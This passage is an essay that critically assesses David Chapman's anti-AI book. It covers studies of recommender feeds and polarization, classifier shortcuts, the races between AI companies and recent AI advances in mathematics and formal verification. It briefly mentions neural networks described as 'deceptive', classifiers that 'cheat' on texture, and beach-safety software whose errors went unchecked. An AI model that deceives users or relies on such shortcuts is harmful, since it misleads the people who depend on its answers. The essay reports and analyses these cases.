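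The largest early experiments suggested that such a feed doesn't change what people believe. Meta let outside academics run several studies on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users and switched a random subset to a chronological feed for three months. The switched users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources. Their views on political issues and their feelings about the other party did not change measurably. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content users saw from politically like-minded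 sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

These results count against a simple version of Chapman's account, in which the algorithm keeps people angry and they calm down without it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised one doubt about the results in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election, which reduced the misinformation that users saw by about a quarter. The comparison group was therefore not using the usual algorithm.

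Two later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one without the company's cooperation, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). During the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved those posts down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of them rated the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about two points colder. The researchers compare this to the change in American attitudes over roughly three years.

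Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the second experiment over seven weeks in 2023 and published it as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Users who moved the other way did not shift back. The researchers attribute this difference to the accounts people follow. They found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose accounts remained in their feeds after they switched to the chronological feed.

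That asymmetry may help explain why the Meta studies found so little, since they switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. It also gives some support to Chapman's fear that shutting down a recommender would not undo its effects. But the experiment changed neither party loyalty nor dislike of the other party, so it is evidence of political influence but not of a slide towards civil conflict.

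### "Overly-online"

When chavenet (2025) linked to the book on the forum MetaFilter, in a post titled *Moderate apocalypses*, one commenter objected that a recommender-driven apocalypse "relies on an overly-online view of human behavior". The commenter also thought that Chapman underestimated how well people adapt, treated political institutions as if outside forces determined what they do, and hyped far-fetched risks by declining to ask how likely they were.

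The experiments partly support this. Two points on a 100-point scale is a small change, and both X studies recruited people who already used X, which most Americans do not. The fourth step of the loop gives Chapman a possible answer, because if politicians and editors adjust to what spreads online, the effects reach people who never open the app. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand individuals cannot detect this, because its treatment and comparison groups have the same politicians and read the same newspapers. The most alarming part of the argument therefore has the least direct evidence. The studies show that feeds can change opinions, but Chapman has to argue for the steps from there to collapse himself.

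Another MetaFilter reader complained that Chapman stretches "AI" to include corporate behaviour, web advertising and various social ills. A third asked whether the root problem was capitalism. Calling a recommender AI is fair, since the large platforms rank posts with neural networks. But a company chose the weights in the formula to suit a business that sells attention. Piccardi and colleagues' extension also used a language model, and it could make people warmer or colder towards their opponents, depending on the researchers' instructions. On Facebook, the feed without algorithmic ranking carried more untrustworthy material. Both findings suggest that the goal a company sets for the software matters more than whether the software is AI, which is a problem for a book called "Better without AI". Chapman's argument about power is consistent with this, because he never separated the machines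 from the people who profit from them.

### Networks that fail in unexpected places

Chapman also argues that neural networks are fundamentally unreliable. According to the summary on Play Podcasts, Gradient Dissent calls them "extremely expensive, poorly understood, unfixably unreliable, deceptive, data hungry, and inherently limited". He thinks researchers built them by trying out variations without a theory to guide them, so nobody can predict where they will fail, whereas an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear. Chapman wants a comparable understanding of how a trained network does its task, and says the field has mostly studied how networks behave in training instead.

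Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, are the best-developed example. Chapman suspected in 2016 that they "cheat" by relying on colour and texture, and cites a 2015 blog post about a classifier that mistook a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. Later research supported much of this. When Geirhos and colleagues (2019) gave classifiers a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the classifiers tended to answer "elephant". Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier that processed small patches of an image separately and ignored how they fitted together. With patches 33 pixels square, its top five guesses included the right label 87.6 percent of the time. Chapman concludes that these classifiers get their power from checking for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns at once.

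Two other works that Chapman's chapter cites complicate the conclusion. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues traced part of a classifier that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below, so it used at least some information about shape. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained a much larger network, with 22 billion adjustable numbers, and tested it on pictures whose shape and texture disagreed. It went by shape in 87 percent of cases, compared with about 96 percent for humans and 20 to 30 percent for most earlier networks. Chapman therefore described a real defect, but it was not inherent in neural networks, because the larger one was mostly free of it.

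Chapman's complaint applies even to highly accurate systems. A system that gets 98 percent of its answers right will seem almost perfect to a user who tries it once on each kind of task, but a business that runs it ten thousand times a day will get about 200 wrong answers. Without a theory of how the network works, the business cannot predict which answers will be wrong.

The harm these errors do depends on where people use the systems. Gradient Dissent cites an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, whose main example is software that Toronto used to predict whether the water at its beaches was safe for swimming. The developer claimed over 90 percent accuracy, but on most of the days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open on the software's advice. Officials said that a human supervisor made the final decision, but the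 supervisor had never overruled the software. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that vendors sell such tools as a way to reduce the need for human judgement, then blame the lack of human judgement when the tools go wrong.

Today's text generators store facts and language skills in the same network, where nobody can easily inspect or correct either. Gradient Dissent discusses separating the two, so that a smaller network handles the language and looks up facts in a database of text that people can check. Chapman thinks such methods could plausibly make text generators cheaper and more reliable, but he asks whether that "would be good, or bad". Two of the book's arguments point to different answers. A system that makes fewer mistakes is safer in a hospital or on a beach, but by Chapman's account of power it is also more useful to anyone who wants to manipulate people or break into computers.

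## What the book wants done, and how its claims have fared

Chapman conditionally opposes building more powerful AI. In the early 2023 version of the introduction, he wrote that people had worked out a few dozen fairly plausible scenarios in which AI turns out badly and none in which it turns out well. "Unless we can find some specific beneficial path" and gain some confidence in taking it, he concluded, "we should shut AI down". In the later text, he still asks for a specific beneficial path, but now one with little chance of catastrophe, and he promises "an immediate 180" on his position if someone finds one.

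Short summaries make Chapman's position sound more absolute than the book does. On the home page of Meaningness, Chapman says that the book explains what readers can do "to stop it", meaning AI in general. But the book does not call for stopping "narrow" AI, which is built for one technical task. Chapman considers this kind "probably feasible, useful, and safe", according to the episode notes to Fluidity (2025).

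The condition has two weaknesses. Chapman declines to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so nobody proposing a path can know what counts as "little chance". The condition also requires people who want to carry on to show a safe path, without requiring a comparable case from people who want a shutdown, even though a shutdown might cause deaths if AI would have produced new medicines. Chapman answers that people can probably get such benefits without powerful AI, so the case for a shutdown depends heavily on a claim about how science works.

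### The seven actions

Chapman recommends seven types of action. A commenter in chavenet's MetaFilter thread listed six of them, leaving out research to make AI safer. The chapter addresses the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organizations, funders and governments, according to the notes to *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023).

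1. End digital surveillance. Individuals can install software that blocks advertising and trackers, and can join campaigns by groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Governments can pursue companies that trade in personal data. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Kochava for selling data that tracked people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship.
2. Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity, which means building systems to be secure from the start. Engineers would do the developing and governments the mandating. Chapman (2023) calls nearly all present systems "radically insecure".
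3. Mistrust machine learning. Users should avoid it, governments should regulate it, and engineers should replace it with something more reliable.
4. Fight unsafe AI with science and engineering. Chapman (2024) thinks researchers have neglected work that would reveal the specific risks of current systems and lead to safer ones. Few AI experiments, in his view, test a meaningful hypothesis, and holding the field to ordinary engineering standards would help.
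5. Spurn artificial ideology. Individuals should resist the political ideas that recommender systems spread. Chapman offers an essay of his own, "Vaster Than Ideology", as a way of getting AI out of one's head.
6. Recognize that AI is probably net harmful. This applies to AI in use now and in the near future, whatever the longer-term risks.
7. Create a negative public image for AI. Chapman argues that the advertising industry pays for most AI research, largely to look good, and that bad publicity would remove the reason to pay.

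The first two are worth doing even if Chapman is wrong about AI. The FBI, for example, recommends blockers as protection against ordinary criminals.

The research programme is in some tension with the call to recognize AI as harmful. In the notes to *AI Is Net Harmful, and, A Negative Public Image For AI* (2024), Chapman wants society to shut current systems down, "not pussyfoot around hoping they can somehow be made safe". Yet research into safer AI rests partly on that hope. The research and the call are compatible if researchers mainly expose faults, since a study showing where a medical classifier fails gives a regulator grounds to withdraw it. They conflict once researchers repair the faults, because a repaired system is harder to describe as net harmful.

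Chapman's theory about funding is also only partly right. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, but Microsoft and Anthropic mainly sell software, computing or access to models. Even an advertising company may invest in AI because it makes its ads more profitable, and in that case a worse image would not remove the motive.

### A small readership, and its replies

The book received little formal criticism. Apart from Matt Arnold's podcast reading, most of the public response was in forum threads. An early thread had 13 comments, and the MetaFilter thread of January 2025 had 21.

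The most useful praise was for Chapman's treatment of AI as a consumer hazard. One early reader liked the idea of legal and social penalties for AI-generated content, similar to those for selling products that contain carcinogens. The reader pointed out that consumer protection has a record of success and needs people with skills quite different from those of AI theorists. But the reader also thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

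Product law fits some of the book's targets better than others. If software wrongly reports that a beach is safe and a swimmer falls ill, there is a seller, a buyer and an injured person. But an ideology that thousands of people assembled from fragments in their feeds has no obvious manufacturer, and no single user could easily prove an injury.

Another reader flatly rejected the claim that nobody has found a scenario with a good outcome. This reader was hopeful mainly because of the "natural abstraction" hypothesis that many different minds studying the same world will arrive at much the same concepts. If that is true, an AI may already have something close to the human concept of a person or an injury, and engineers could more easily specify what it should protect. This suggests alignment may be feasible, but it is not yet the "specific beneficial path" Chapman asks for, which would also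 have to cover who controls the AI and what they do with it.

A third objection was about incentives. Suppose a company expects to gain g from building a powerful AI and would lose L in a catastrophe. It is deciding alone, and its own work raises the probability of catastrophe by only ε, because its rivals will carry on regardless. It then does better by racing whenever

```
g > ε · L
```

This can hold for every company even if the risk they create together is large and all of them would prefer a general halt. When one commenter made the argument in words, another asked how racing could be rational for someone it was very likely to kill. Under the formula, it can be rational because each company's choice depends on the risk it adds, not the total, and a company that stopped alone would save hardly anyone.

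One reader suggested an AI treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, but doubted that anyone could monitor AI development well enough. Another expected the world to ban strong AI only after a huge disaster that stopped short of extinction, which would be one of Chapman's moderate apocalypses.

The race is a serious problem for the shutdown but not for everything on Chapman's list. A country that secures its hospitals and power stations or passes privacy laws is safer even if every other country keeps building AI. Chapman acknowledges at the end of the book that no realistic approach to AI can avoid questions of power and social organization, but he has no mechanism to make companies or states stop together.

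### Does science need AI?

Chapman thinks society could dramatically accelerate science without powerful AI if it stopped obstructing research. To find out what holds science back, he suggests looking at what the best scientists do. People who expect AI to transform research tend to assume that the shortage is of intelligence, whereas he thinks breakthroughs depend on unusual communities, which he calls "scenius", a borrowed word for communal genius. He also argues that progress needs experiments, and that proposals to speed it up by having AI automate them "appear mistaken".

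Other writers have reached similar conclusions independently. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* also argues that the main bottleneck isn't technological. It cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 69 percent of scientists from a large American association said projects expected to bring quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) question the common-sense view that science must speed up if AI helps at every stage, from reading the literature to reviewing papers. They point to a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce more without making more progress.

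In mathematics, events have gone against Chapman. In May 2026 an OpenAI model improved on Paul Erdős's 1946 approach to the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *The case for AI safety*, by feifan, quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers calling it "a milestone in AI mathematics". On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reported on the proof in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026), and a committee of five outside experts accepted it that month. It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, about the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In November there was also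 a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers.

These are major discoveries, and they came faster than Chapman's argument would suggest. His point about communities still has some force, because the Yang–Mills proof depends on earlier human work. The committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that this work had not received proper credit.

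Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because proofs don't have to wait for experiments, and a computer can check a fully formal proof. Chapman's complaint that neural networks make unpredictable mistakes matters much less when a separate program rejects every mistaken proof.

Laboratory science has neither advantage. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists the delays biologists face. Cells have to grow in culture, sequencing machines have queues, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Some mouse models of disease give no useful result until the animals have aged. Ethics boards, biosafety approvals and legal agreements between universities add further months. Experiments also fail and have to be repeated.

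A simple calculation shows how much such waiting limits the gain. Suppose reading, designing and analysing take up 30 percent of a project, laboratory work and approvals take up the other 70 percent, and AI makes the first part ten times as fast:

```
speed-up = 1 / (0.70 + 0.30/10) ≈ 1.37
```

The project runs only 1.37 times as fast, and even if thinking took no time, it would run only 1.43 times as fast. In pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, the same AI would make the project almost ten times as fast.

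The calculation assumes that the number of experiments stays the same, but AI may reduce it by suggesting better ones. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes general-purpose models designing new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). At that rate, a laboratory that made 40 designs could expect four or five to bind.

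That would save a biologist some rounds of trial and error, but binding to a target is only an early step toward a medicine, and the laboratory still had to make the proteins to find out which ones bound. The result also complicates Chapman's preference for narrow AI, because a general-purpose model did work that biologists usually give to specialized ones, although specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Chapman's prediction has therefore failed in mathematics but is still open in laboratory science.

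The main text was already in tension with Gradient Dissent on this point. It says AI may be irrelevant to progress, while in Gradient Dissent Chapman worries that text generators might reach superhuman reasoning. Chapman can hold both views only if reasoning is seldom what science lacks, which may be true of research that needs a mouse colony but was not true of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Security from the start

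Chapman's demand for intrinsic cybersecurity has held up well, though AI has turned out to be part of the remedy. The strictest way to build a secure program is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program has some property on every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. Chapman's correctness proof for TWEAK had the same aim as formal verification.

Proofs about working software have usually taken too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with a partner, Theorem, in which its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first found and patched bugs that would have made the property false.

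Each proof is limited in scope. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error, and a system assembled from verified libraries can still have a weak password. The ability to find bugs also helps attackers, who need only one unfixed bug.

Chapman blamed insecurity on a lack of incentives, and faster proofs do not create any. They do make his proposed mandate more practical, since a government can more reasonably require a proof that takes a model a few days than one that takes a team of engineers years. But the speedup came from a general-purpose language model, the kind of system that Chapman wanted society to shut down.

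### A bad image that critics did not create

By late 2026, AI in the United States had much of the negative image that Chapman had hoped to give it. Most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 21 percent had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026).

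Public opinion can turn, then, but there is no sign that a book with so few readers turned it. Opponents' reasons also differed from the book's. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) found that they were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may not object to a chatbot that runs elsewhere.

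People inside and outside the industry also doubt that publicity is the main cause. In an August statement quoted by Willison (2026), the head of Anthropic agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades. He did not think warnings from AI leaders were mainly responsible, or that a glitzy marketing campaign would win the trust back. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the journalist Nilay Patel, a harsh critic of the industry, gave a similar account after the November elections, quoted in another entry by Willison (2026). Patel blamed high costs, benefits that "are not real" and executives' closeness to the White House, and thought only better products could repair the damage.

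Bad publicity has not stopped investment either. Patel noted that the companies were spending more on AI products than they earned from them. One commenter in chavenet's thread had suggested that some warnings might even help companies raise money, and used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that makes AI sound so powerful that investors want a share. Chapman's criticism of unreliable products is less likely to have that effect than his talk of apocalypse.

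### What Chapman says now

Chapman has not withdrawn the book's conclusion. On the Meaningness home page, he still calls AI "harmful and risky" and says promises of a utopian future lack any specific substance.

His newsletter is mostly about other subjects. In a 2026 conversation about the philosopher John Vervaeke, Chapman mentioned that his doctoral thesis was about how an agent tells what is relevant, the problem Dreyfus said Pengi avoided. Chapman published the transcript with a warning that it was "Generated by 'AI,' inaccurate and in places misleading". He evidently finds AI useful enough for a rough transcript, and his warning follows the book's advice to mistrust it.

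Chapman's most direct recent statement on superintelligent AI is *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (Chapman, 2026), an essay dated 26 October 2026. He writes that such AI may well cause doom, may bring about a eucatastrophe (a sudden turn of events that averts disaster), or may never arrive. "I have no idea", he adds, and he thinks nobody else does either. This is a change of emphasis from the book, where he concentrated on disasters short of extinction and called it futile to reason about infinitely good or infinitely bad futures.

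The essay also takes up the book's last chapter, in which Chapman invited readers to imagine futures they would like. He argues that people who cannot imagine a good future are less likely to get one. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had compared the arrival of superintelligence to an opaque wall across the future. Chapman accepts that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, but thinks people can imagine what they would do, because they "won't be all that different" if they survive and remain human. He is more interested in what people would find meaningful in that world than in its technology. This helps to describe a good future, but his condition for dropping the call for a shutdown was a safe way to reach one.
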